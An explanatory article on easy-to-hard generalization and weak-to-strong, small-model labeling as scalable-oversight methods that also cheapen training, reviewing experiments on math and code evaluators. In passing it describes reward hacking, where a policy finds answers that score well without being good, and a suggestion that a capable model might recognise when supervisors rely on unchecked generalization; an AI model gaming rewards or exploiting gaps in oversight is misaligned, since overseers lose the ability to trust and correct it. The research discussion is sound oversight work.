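# Easy-to-hard generalization and small-model labelers: oversight methods that also make AI training cheaper

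## What are easy-to-hard generalization and small-model labeling, and why are they called dual-use?

Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when an AI model supervised only on easy problems also performs well on hard ones. Small-model labeling means using a smaller model to supply the labels, training examples, scores or data selection for training a larger one. AI safety researchers study both because they expect AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably check, and they want a way to supervise those systems. Companies that train AI models are interested because labels cost money, and a model that learns well from labels for easy problems or from machine-made labels costs less to train.

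In AI training, a label is the information used to show a model what a good output is, such as the correct answer to a question, a mark for an essay or a choice between two replies. People label easy problems quickly and mostly correctly, but hard problems take longer, need rarer expertise and lead to more mistakes. People who have or are studying for a PhD get as many as 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong, even though the questions have objectively right answers, according to a figure cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024).

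Some work can't be labeled reliably, no matter how much money is spent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks do not. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Problems arise when human judgement of a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, as it can be when deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety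 of a future system. Random mistakes tend to average out as labels accumulate, but systematic ones do not, and a model that trains on them learns to produce work whose errors reviewers are unlikely to catch.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, developers can either train on easier tasks and rely on the model to generalise, or improve the supervision, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues call the second approach "scalable oversight", a term that other researchers, including Hase and colleagues, use for the whole problem.

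### How training uses labels

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text already contains the word to predict. The resulting base model knows a lot but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large base model from Meta receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about governors, senators, gambling regulations and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a model that has had further training, which developers call post-training, outputs only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

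The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model until it tends to produce responses like them. Each label is a complete worked answer, so whoever writes it must be able to do the task.

Reinforcement learning requires less of the labeler. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score the reward. Any model that does the scoring is an evaluator. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, which is much of why researchers hope easy-to-hard generalization will work.

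A reward model is an evaluator that has learned to output a number. In the standard recipe people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for answers A and B, the implied probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training shifts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people actually made, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It already stretches human labor a long way, since a reward model built from a limited set of comparisons can score any number of answers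 that no person ever reads.

A known weakness is that a policy can find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that reward models are especially vulnerable to this when the answers differ from those they were trained on. An evaluator trained on easy problems must score such answers when it is used on hard ones.

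Reward models for reasoning come in two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step is correct. If a ten-line algebra solution has a sign error on line four, a good ORM gives the whole solution a low score, while a good PRM gives line four a low score. Labeling steps by hand for a PRM is laborious because someone has to read every line. Developers can also estimate the labels automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

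A verifiable reward needs no learned evaluator. A program compares the final answer with a known one, runs the policy's code against tests, or checks a formal proof. This approach has worked very well in mathematics and programming, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* notes that it does not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. It can also still require labels. An answer-matching program needs the correct answer, so it cannot score attempts at a problem that nobody has solved. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that a reward model trained on easy problems can score such attempts. Its scores may be inaccurate. A proof checker also works without a known answer, but it needs a formal statement of what the policy has to prove.

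### Few good labels or many bad ones

Discussions of this research often conflate two different shortages. In the easy-to-hard case, the labels are correct but don't cover the problems that matter. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a case where the developer has a pretrained model, a set of easy examples with labels, and a set of hard examples without labels. Sun and colleagues, for example, used competition mathematics problems in five grades of difficulty, with solutions for the lower three and only the questions for the upper two.

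In the weak-to-strong case, the labels cover the target problems, but many of the labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the fallible human. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model does better than its teacher instead of copying the teacher's mistakes. This reverses ordinary distillation, in which a large model teaches a small one.

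In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Peter Hase explains how the same labeler could produce either an easy-to-hard or a weak-to-strong training set. For example, a labeler might write down a probability for each option on four-way multiple-choice questions, giving 1, 0, 0, 0 when they know the answer and 0.25 for every option when they have no idea. The training set is easy-to-hard if it keeps only the questions on which the labeler is confident, as measured by how concentrated the probabilities are, and weak-to-strong if it keeps every question, including the guesses.

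Hase's account assumes that labelers know the limits of their knowledge. When a labeler is confidently wrong, bad labels enter the supposedly clean set, and the two cases become harder to tell apart. This is a concern for the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where reviewers may not notice that their judgement has failed.

Small-model labeling is a practice that may or may not lead to weak-to-strong generalization. A small model can be good enough at a narrow job, such as filtering out junk web pages, that the larger model has no faulty teacher to surpass. The term "AI labeler" is broader and covers a model of any size that does labeling work a person would otherwise do, including one larger than the model in training.

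The usual explanation for why a model can outperform its supervision is that it already learned most of the relevant skills in pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the developer wants.

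That explanation also limits what the experiments can show. In the AXRP interview, Hase distinguishes tasks that a model probably knows how to do from new tasks, whose solutions require something missing from the training data. Older research on new tasks found that neural networks often fail to combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways. Exam questions resemble a lot of pretraining text, so good results on them are evidence about tasks the model probably knows how to do.

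### Measuring how much the substitute supervision recovers

Researchers use two similar-looking ratios to express how well incomplete or faulty supervision works. Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels. The strong ceiling is the same model after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the faulty labels worked as well as correct ones.

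Hase and colleagues use the supervision gap recovered, with all three scores measured on hard test problems:

SGR = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

"Untrained" here means pretrained but not trained on the task. If the untrained model scores 70%, and would score 86% after training on easy problems or 90% after training on hard ones, the SGR is 16/20, or 80%.

PGR's baseline is the supervisor's own performance, while SGR's is the large model's performance with no supervision. The student in the PGR example scores 75%. If the same model had scored 70% before training on the weak labels, its PGR would still be 0.5, but training on the weak labels would have added only 5 of the 20 points that correct labels would have added. If it had scored 78%, its PGR would again be 0.5, even though training on the weak labels would have made it worse. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues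 found that some large models with very weak teachers did worse than the same models with no fine-tuning.

Both ratios become unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. If hard training lifts a model only from 70% to 72%, one percentage point of noise in the easy-trained score moves the SGR by 50 percentage points. Both ratios can also exceed 1. Sun and colleagues chose not to report either ratio because their models trained on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on the full range.

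Computing either ratio also requires correct answers to the hard problems, which is a more basic limitation. Experimenters have those answers and withhold them from training. Nobody has them for tasks that humans can't check, so a high PGR or SGR on today's benchmarks is only evidence by analogy that a method would work on such tasks. A company that just wants to save money can pay experts to label a few hundred hard problems as a test, instead of the many thousands it would have needed for training.

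### What "dual-use" means here

"Dual-use" has more than one meaning in AI writing. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the concern is that a technique that makes a system follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to someone with harmful aims. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, use the term for alignment findings that help reduce large-scale risks but also speed progress towards potentially dangerous capabilities. The second meaning applies here, widened to include findings that make progress cheaper as well as faster.

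A method that lets people supervise work they cannot check also lets a developer avoid paying for checks that people could do. The training procedure is the same whether labels are missing because nobody could produce them or because nobody wanted to pay for them.

Safety researchers have described these practical benefits themselves. Burns and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that success would make current models more convenient to align. Jan Leike, one of their co-authors, suggests in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the technique could reduce the number of examples that other oversight methods need. Hase and colleagues argue that easy data can be the better choice when hard data costs more or contains more errors. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) argues that if training on easy tasks improves performance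 on hard ones, existing datasets might be enough to extend what models can do, but it found that such generalization is limited.

However, a method could be good enough to make training cheaper well before it is reliable enough for oversight. A company can accept a method that is right on average and occasionally fails, as long as it improves results on the company's test set, but oversight has to work even in cases nobody can test. Leike calls relying on generalization in those cases a "leap of faith" and adds that a very capable model might recognise when its supervisors are taking it. A more immediate concern is that none of the easy-to-hard or label-free methods Canavan and colleagues tried performed reliably on data with distracting features, such as a character in the prompt who endorses one of the solutions.

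How much the capability side matters is also debatable. Guest and colleagues describe how alignment work can speed up development by making systems more useful, so that they earn more revenue to pay for the next round of training. But they doubt that incidental technical insights from safety research add much, since so many people are already trying to build more capable systems.

"Cheaper" can refer to three different savings. A developer may buy fewer hard labels by training on school-level problems with known answers instead of paying experts to solve graduate-level ones. It may pay less per label by having a model produce the same number of labels. Or it may need less computation to reach the same capability, as when a small model filters out poor documents and the large model reaches the same test score after processing less text.

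Evidence for one of these savings is not evidence for the others, and saving in one area can raise spending in another. For example, an evaluator that replaces expert labels has to score the policy's answers throughout reinforcement learning, so the developer spends less on experts but more on computing. The total saving also depends on the size of each budget. If labels account for 2% of the cost of a training run, cutting their price by 90% lowers the total by 1.8%.

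## Can an evaluator trained on easy problems supervise a policy on harder ones?

Evaluators trained on easy problems can pick out better solutions to harder ones, at least in mathematics and programming. There is much less evidence that they can train a policy to solve harder problems. Both findings began with a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues, partly funded by an OpenAI grant for alignment research.

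### The 2024 experiment

The competition problems came from MATH, a collection of 12,500. Sun and colleagues used levels 1 to 3, with solutions, as the easy problems and levels 4 and 5, with questions only, as the hard ones. They held out MATH500, a standard sample of 500 problems from all five levels, for testing and another 500 problems for choosing between versions of a model.

The policies and evaluators all started from Llemma, a language model with extra pretraining on mathematics. It comes in two sizes, 7B and 34B, named for their 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The easy solutions came from two datasets. PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, with human marks on every step. MetaMath contains solutions by ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues took step labels for these from Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose labels are estimated automatically from final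 answers. They describe the solutions as simulated human demonstrations, but models much stronger than Llemma wrote them, and human-written solutions to the same problems might have given different results.

Sun and colleagues first tested policies without an evaluator and found that supervised fine-tuning on solutions to easy problems worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on solutions from every level. With PRM800K, the 7B policy scored 19.8% on MATH500 after easy training and 20.6% after full training. The largest gap was for the 34B policy with MetaMath, at 32.2% against 35.4%. On the hard test problems alone, the easy-trained 7B policies did slightly better than the fully trained ones. Solutions to hard problems therefore helped these models little, so an evaluator had little lost accuracy to recover.

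Sun and colleagues then trained three kinds of evaluator on the easy problems. To train the outcome reward model (ORM), they had the policy write 32 solutions to each question and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They trained the process reward model (PRM) on the step labels. They trained the third, which they call an outcome and process reward model (OPRM), on a mix of both sets of labels, so it scores each step and the whole solution.

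On balanced test sets, where guessing would be right half the time, the 7B PRM judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of whole solutions. The ORM judged 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of solutions correctly. The OPRM came close to the PRM on steps, at 79.8%, and beat both on whole solutions, at 74.4%. Its advantage depended on human step labels. With Math-Shepherd's labels instead, adding outcome data made no significant difference, probably because those labels already come from final answers.

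### Choosing among many solutions

The simplest use of an evaluator is reranking, which requires no further training of the policy. The policy writes many solutions to the same problem, and the evaluator helps choose one. Best-of-n chooses the solution with the highest score. This is risky when the evaluator sometimes overrates bad solutions, because each additional solution is another chance for a bad one to get the highest score.

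Majority voting needs no evaluator. It takes the final answer that appears most often. Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reach each answer:

W(a) = sum of r(y) over every sampled solution y whose final answer is a

Here r(y) is the evaluator's score for solution y, and the method picks the answer with the largest W. If every score were 1, this would be majority voting. Sun and colleagues computed r(y) by multiplying the scores of the individual steps, so one step with a score near zero gives the whole solution a score near zero.

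In one real case, weighted voting overturned the majority vote. The problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel one kilometer at the same speed. The robot moves at 400 meters an hour, so the answer is 10 meters. The policy answered 36 in 139 of its solutions, because it mixed up hours and seconds, and 10 in 99 of them. The evaluator's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so weighted voting chose the right answer. Solutions that answered 10 scored only about 0.24 on average, but that was about three times the average for those that answered 36.

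With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B policy scored 52.5% on MATH500 using weighted voting with a 34B OPRM, and 46.5% using majority voting. The difference is about 30 problems, roughly 14 easy and 16 hard. Best-of-n did no better than majority voting, at 46.3%. Sun and colleagues suspect that picking only the highest-scoring solution exploits errors in the evaluator's scores.

A smaller evaluator also helped a larger policy. With the 7B OPRM scoring the 34B policy's solutions, weighted voting solved 50.7% of problems, and about half of the additional problems it solved were again hard ones. Best-of-n with the same pair solved only 43.0%, which is worse than ignoring the evaluator. How a developer uses a weak evaluator's scores can matter more than the evaluator's size.

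Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than policies do, citing weighted voting's larger advantage on harder problems. For the 34B models, that advantage is clearly larger only in relative terms. Accuracy rose from 26.4% to about 32.5% on hard problems and from 68.5% to 74.4% on easy ones. Both gains are about 6 percentage points, but the relative gain is almost a quarter on hard problems and about 9% on easy ones. The comparison also lacks an evaluator trained on hard problems, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost by training without labels for them.

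Reranking is limited to the solutions the policy has generated. For many level 5 problems, none of these was correct, no matter how many the policy generated. Reranking also takes a lot of compute, since the developer has to generate and score a thousand solutions to each problem.

Sun and colleagues repeated the reranking test on APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. They trained a policy and an ORM on introductory problems only. The 34B policy's best-guess programs passed every test for 40 of the 500 problems in the test set. When the ORM chose from 16 programs per problem, the count rose to 65. Of the 25 additional problems, nine were introductory, 14 were interview level and two were competition level.

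Some of that increase comes from having 16 attempts instead of one. Sun and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the 16 programs was correct, which is the best any evaluator could achieve by choosing among them. Relative to that limit, the ORM did worse as the problems got harder. It chose a correct program for 30 of the 44 introductory problems that had one, 32 of 55 interview problems and 3 of 8 competition problems. The competition figure rests on very few cases, but the pattern fits an evaluator whose accuracy declines gradually outside its training range.

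### What reinforcement learning added

To be cheaper to run, a model would have to get the answer right on the first attempt rather than after a thousand. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the 7B policy by three methods, using their evaluators as the source of reward.

In reinforced self-training (ReST), the policy writes 32 solutions to each question, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the policy trains on them as if they were demonstrations. Performance began to fall after two rounds. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of solutions to the same question and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Sun and colleagues repeated DPO for up to five rounds, with fresh solutions each time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) scores solutions throughout training and adjusts the policy in small steps, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

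The best result was 34.0% on MATH500, up from 28.8% for the same policy after supervised fine-tuning on MetaMath. The best earlier result from reinforcement learning (RL) was 33.0%, from a model trained on all five levels. That one-point difference is five of the 500 problems, and chance alone could easily produce it.

Converting the percentages to problem counts also shows where the improvement happened. Sun and colleagues do not state how many of the 500 test problems are easy, but a split of 238 easy and 262 hard reproduces every percentage in their RL results. The table gives the counts for the most useful comparisons, where "answer check" means a verifiable reward based on the final answer.

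| Training of the 7B policy | Questions used in RL | Source of reward | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, fine-tuning only | none | none | 67 | 32 | 99 |
| PRM800K, PPO | easy | answer check | 100 | 37 | 137 |
| PRM800K, PPO | all | answer check on all levels | 100 | 28 | 128 |
| PRM800K, PPO | all | PRM, plus answer check on easy | 108 | 39 | 147 |
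| MetaMath, fine-tuning only | none | none | 105 | 39 | 144 |
| MetaMath, PPO | easy | answer check | 121 | 40 | 161 |
| MetaMath, PPO | all | answer check on all levels | 121 | 35 | 156 |
| MetaMath, PPO | all | PRM, plus answer check on easy | 128 | 42 | 170 |
| MetaMath, DPO | easy | PRM, plus answer check on easy | 128 | 42 | 170 |
| MetaMath, DPO | all | PRM, plus answer check on easy | 118 | 28 | 146 |

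With MetaMath, the rise from 28.8% to 34.0% means the policy solved 26 more problems, 23 easy and 3 hard. With PRM800K, it solved 48 more, 41 easy and 7 hard. If a policy solves 15% of hard problems, its score would vary by about six problems between random samples of 262, so neither hard gain is clearly more than noise. The gains on easy problems are too large to dismiss as noise, although the MetaMath baseline is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues report 30.0% for what appears to be the same fine-tuned policy, which would cut the gain to 20 problems, still with only 3 hard ones.

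The table also casts doubt on how much the evaluator helped by scoring hard problems. DPO on easy questions alone reached 34.0%, the same as PPO on all questions, so the best MetaMath score did not require the evaluator to score any hard problems during training.

With PPO, training on all the questions instead of only the easy ones raises the total solved by 10 problems with PRM800K and by 9 with MetaMath. Only two of the extra problems are hard in each case. The runs on all questions also used rewards from the PRM, which the runs on easy questions did not, so either change could explain the difference.

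The DPO runs on MetaMath come closer to isolating the effect of hard questions, since both used the PRM. Adding the hard questions lowered the total number of problems solved from 170 to 146 and the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. However, Sun and colleagues do not explain in their description of the method how hard questions without known answers entered training. They formed training pairs only from solutions whose scores differed by more than 1.0. The PRM's score lies between 0 and 1, and a correct final answer adds 1, so a question without a known answer could not produce a large enough difference.

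Sun and colleagues emphasize that a policy trained with answers to only the easy problems can beat one trained with answers to all of them. For PPO on PRM800K, the counts were 147 and 128. But PPO with answer checks on easy questions alone, and no learned evaluator, also beat the fully labeled run, by 137 to 128. Correct answers to hard questions seem to have hurt this policy more than they helped. One plausible reason is that Llemma initially solved only about one hard problem in eight, so most of its attempts at those problems earned no reward and taught it little. That would make full supervision an easy baseline to beat.

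The experiment still used some labels for hard problems. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on their 500 validation problems, which came from all five difficulty levels. This method wouldn't work for problems that nobody can solve.

### Why the reranking results are stronger evidence

Reranking doesn't change the policy, and weighted and majority voting use the same kind of samples, so the difference between them comes from the evaluator's scores. About half of that difference was on hard problems. When RL changes the policy, a higher test score can have many causes.

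One possible cause is a change in the form of the answers. After PPO on PRM800K, the policy wrote in short lines that mostly begin with "So" or "And". Sun and colleagues think this large shift in style may explain why PPO worked so well from a weak starting policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews experiments on later models in which even rewards with little or no connection to correctness substantially improved mathematics scores. Researchers often attribute such gains to better-structured answers rather than new ways of reasoning. A rise in accuracy after RL is therefore weak evidence that the reward was accurate.

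An evaluator that reranks solutions well may still fail in RL. Reranking chooses among solutions the policy would have written anyway, while RL gives the policy an opportunity for reward hacking. An evaluator's test accuracy can also be a poor predictor of its value in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give one immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed tests, but in 7 of 8 matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak ratings from a separate evaluator. The study did not test easy-to-hard transfer, but its results are a reason to test evaluators in RL training as well as on fixed tests.

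### From grade-school to competition mathematics

Levels 3 and 4 of MATH are adjacent, so the problems in one are probably similar to those an evaluator trained on the other has seen. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested a bigger jump by training evaluators on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and using them to choose among solutions to MATH500.

Their evaluators also work differently. Sun and colleagues added a component to the language model that outputs a number. Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model whether the answer is correct and take the probability that its next word is "Yes" as the score. In the better version, the model first writes out a check of the solution line by line. Such checks can contain mistakes of their own, so the evaluator writes K of them and averages the results:

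score = (1/K) × sum over k of P("Yes" | problem, solution, check k)

Zhang and colleagues normally used K = 32. To get training examples without having people write the checks, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, check its own solutions to GSM8K problems. They showed it a reference solution that reached the right answer and discarded the checks with the wrong verdict.

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 28% of MATH500 on its own and 44.6% when the evaluator, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, chose among 32 of its solutions. One solution simplified 3(x − 8)/2 − 1 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. An ordinary evaluator that outputs only a number scored the solution 0.827. The evaluator that writes out checks recalculated the line, found the error and scored the solution 0.438.

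The comparison with 28% makes the evaluator look better than it should, because the 28% came from a single attempt, while the evaluator chose from 32. Majority voting is a fairer baseline, and the evaluator beat that too. By writing out its checks, the evaluator also did as well with about five solutions to choose from as the ordinary evaluator did with 32.

Zhang and colleagues used even harder questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Their evaluators had still been trained on nothing harder than grade-school problems.

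| MMLU subject | One attempt | Ordinary evaluator | Evaluator that writes out checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The ordinary evaluator accounts for most of the improvement in every row, though this table also has the problem of comparing one attempt with many. Written checks add more in the harder subjects, from 0.5 points in elementary mathematics to 3.5 points in abstract algebra. That fits the idea that an evaluator that judges a solution by its general look has more trouble with unfamiliar material than one that works through the argument.

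Gemma must have learned its abstract algebra in pretraining, and the grade-school examples taught it to use that knowledge to judge solutions. Training still helped, and Zhang and colleagues found that the smaller Gemma models judged better after it than the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro did with prompting alone. The method needs a lot of computing, though, because it generates 32 checks for each of 32 solutions, or 1,024 per problem.

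Zhang and colleagues left RL with these evaluators to future work, so their results extend the evidence for reranking, but not for training, to a much wider gap in difficulty.

### Tests with newer models

Llemma was weak at math even by 2024 standards. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test with more capable models. It used the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math and a 1.5B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

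One method trains a single model to both solve problems and evaluate solutions. During RL on MATH, the model writes solutions and a program checks the final answers. The results serve both as the reward and as labels for training the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. Since RL produces the labeled solutions anyway, training the evaluator adds very little to the total cost. After training, the model writes many solutions to a new problem and scores them itself.

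Sareen and colleagues tested their jointly trained model on MATH², a harder set in which every problem combines two distinct skills from MATH. It did better than a model with the same RL but no training as an evaluator, across different numbers of solutions. It was also more than 10% more accurate on graduate-level physics questions with 512 solutions per question. On problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-n with at least eight solutions. Sun and colleagues found the same ranking of the three methods with Llemma.

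However, the reward in this experiment always came from known answers, and the evaluator only chose among finished solutions. Joint training improved the model's first attempts, including on the harder problems, which suggests that learning to judge solutions can help a model solve problems. That effect is different from an evaluator guiding a policy on problems without known answers.

Two other papers on RL with easy problems reached conflicting conclusions. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) introduces EasyRL, which starts from a small amount of easy labeled data (10%) and then improves the model over several rounds. It raised math performance by 12.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but by only 3.5% for a 3B Llama model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 5.3% between the first and third rounds, so a good part of its improvement came from the later rounds.

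*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels and gave them all the same balanced test. The models trained on the top two levels did best overall and still solved the easy problems. Those trained on easier levels did not generalise to harder problems. Sun and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with PPO on PRM800K, where a model trained on hard questions with their answers solved 24 hard problems and one trained on easy questions solved 37. The strength of the starting policy may explain some of the disagreement. A model that already solves a fair number of hard problems has successes to learn from, whereas Llemma, the model Sun and colleagues used, had few.

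The leading methods for training models in mathematics now rely less on learned evaluators. Sun and van der Schaar describe a shift to verifiable rewards, as in DeepSeek-R1. When the answer is known, these rewards are cheaper than an evaluator and much harder to exploit. An evaluator trained on easy problems is therefore mainly useful for problems with no known answer, which later RL experiments have tested least.

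### Is judging really easier than solving?

Sun and colleagues built their method on the observation that evaluation is easier than generation. Computer science supports this observation with problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A finished Sudoku grid takes a minute to check by scanning its rows, columns and boxes, however long it took to fill in. Sun and van der Schaar note a similar pattern in human labeling, where people are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing one.

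Even if judging is easier than solving at every level of difficulty, an evaluator's accuracy could still fall quickly on problems harder than those it trained on. The argument for transfer has to be that hard solutions contain mostly the same kinds of steps as easy ones. A level 5 solution may need an idea that the policy rarely produces, but most lines of the written solution are substitutions and rearrangements like those in a level 2 solution. An evaluator can check those lines without having to produce the idea.

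Some evidence suggests that evaluators do work this way. An ORM is trained only on whether final answers are right, so it could in principle solve each problem and compare answers. But Sun and colleagues found that their ORM's judgements agreed more closely with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The ORM had apparently learned to recognise sound steps, a skill that transfers better to harder problems than calculating the answers to easy ones.

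If that explanation is right, transfer should be best where errors show up in individual lines or where an answer is easy to test. This fits the results by subject: Sun and colleagues' evaluators generalised best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. *Heimdall* (2025), which trained an evaluator by RL to 94.5% accuracy, notes that checking backwards from the answer is efficient for problems such as solving equations. For example, x = 3 can be checked by substituting it into the equation. A count of 1,260 seating arrangements can't be checked this way, and a solution that counts some arrangements twice may have no faulty line of arithmetic.

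*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared many models as solvers and as judges and found the same kind of divide between tasks. Judges had the greatest advantage over solvers on Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles, and GSM8K and AIME math problems. On other tasks, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Judges were also less accurate on tasks where solvers were less accurate, so evaluators tend to be least accurate on the problems where a policy most needs supervision.

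*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more optimistic result on open-ended problems at the limit of what models could do. Three models checked their own solutions, and human annotators marked every step. On nearly all problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This means the models did better than a judge that approves every step, which would agree with the annotators 70% of the time if 70% of the steps were right. It doesn't show how many of the actual errors the models caught.

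Catching errors also gets harder as policies improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) varied the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model writing the solutions and the strength of the judge. Problem difficulty mainly affected how well judges recognised correct solutions. The strength of the model writing the solutions mainly affected how well judges detected wrong ones, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators judged solutions from Llemma policies, whose mistakes could be as obvious as confusing hours with seconds. Someone supervising a policy more capable than themselves would need an evaluator trained on easy problems, where mistakes are often plain, to find the few subtle ones in work that is mostly right.

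## How far up the difficulty scale does easy supervision reach?

Labels for easy problems can work almost as well as labels for hard ones, especially when the model already has the knowledge that the hard problems test. They help less as the gap in difficulty widens, and a wide enough gap can leave a model no better at hard problems than before training. Researchers have published opposite conclusions, largely because they measured difficulty differently and started from different models.

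### Difficulty as people judge it

The most optimistic results come from Hase and colleagues, who used four sets of questions. ARC has science questions from grades 3 to 8. Their MMLU subset has high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems.

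The study measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect what makes a question hard for people: its grade level, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it requires, its length, the length of its answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how low a probability the right answer gets from models with about 7 billion parameters. These measures correlate only weakly, so a question can be hard by one and easy by another.

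Hase and colleagues "trained" Llama-2-70b, a base model, by putting up to ten solved examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. They also tried fine-tuning and simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, using 160 examples. The table gives the supervision gap recovered (SGR) for the prompting method, on hard test questions only.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR | 95% confidence interval |
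|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| MMLU | high school | college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |

Only the ARC estimate is precise. Each of the others is based on 333 to 603 hard questions, and the StrategyQA interval includes zero benefit from easy examples. The usual summary, that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap, gives the central estimates without their uncertainty.

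Across GSM8K questions of all difficulties, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% with no examples in the prompt and 56.2% with eight. Eight word problems are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the examples must have drawn out an ability it already had. Part of what they convey is the expected form of an answer. Hase and colleagues tested whether format explained the gains on MMLU and StrategyQA by writing prompts with trivially simple questions in the right format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on which examples the prompt contained, so format isn't the whole explanation there. They did not run this test on GSM8K, where the jump was largest.

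Hase and colleagues also widened the difficulty gap by using ARC examples to prepare the model for college questions. The SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples. A handful of 3rd-grade questions therefore provided more than half the benefit of college-level examples, but the benefit clearly fell as the gap widened.

Easy labels can be the better purchase even if each one is less useful than a hard label. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one and compared classifiers trained for the same total cost. More often than not, the larger set of easy examples gave better results on hard questions. They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often. On MMLU, easy labels gave better results once 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

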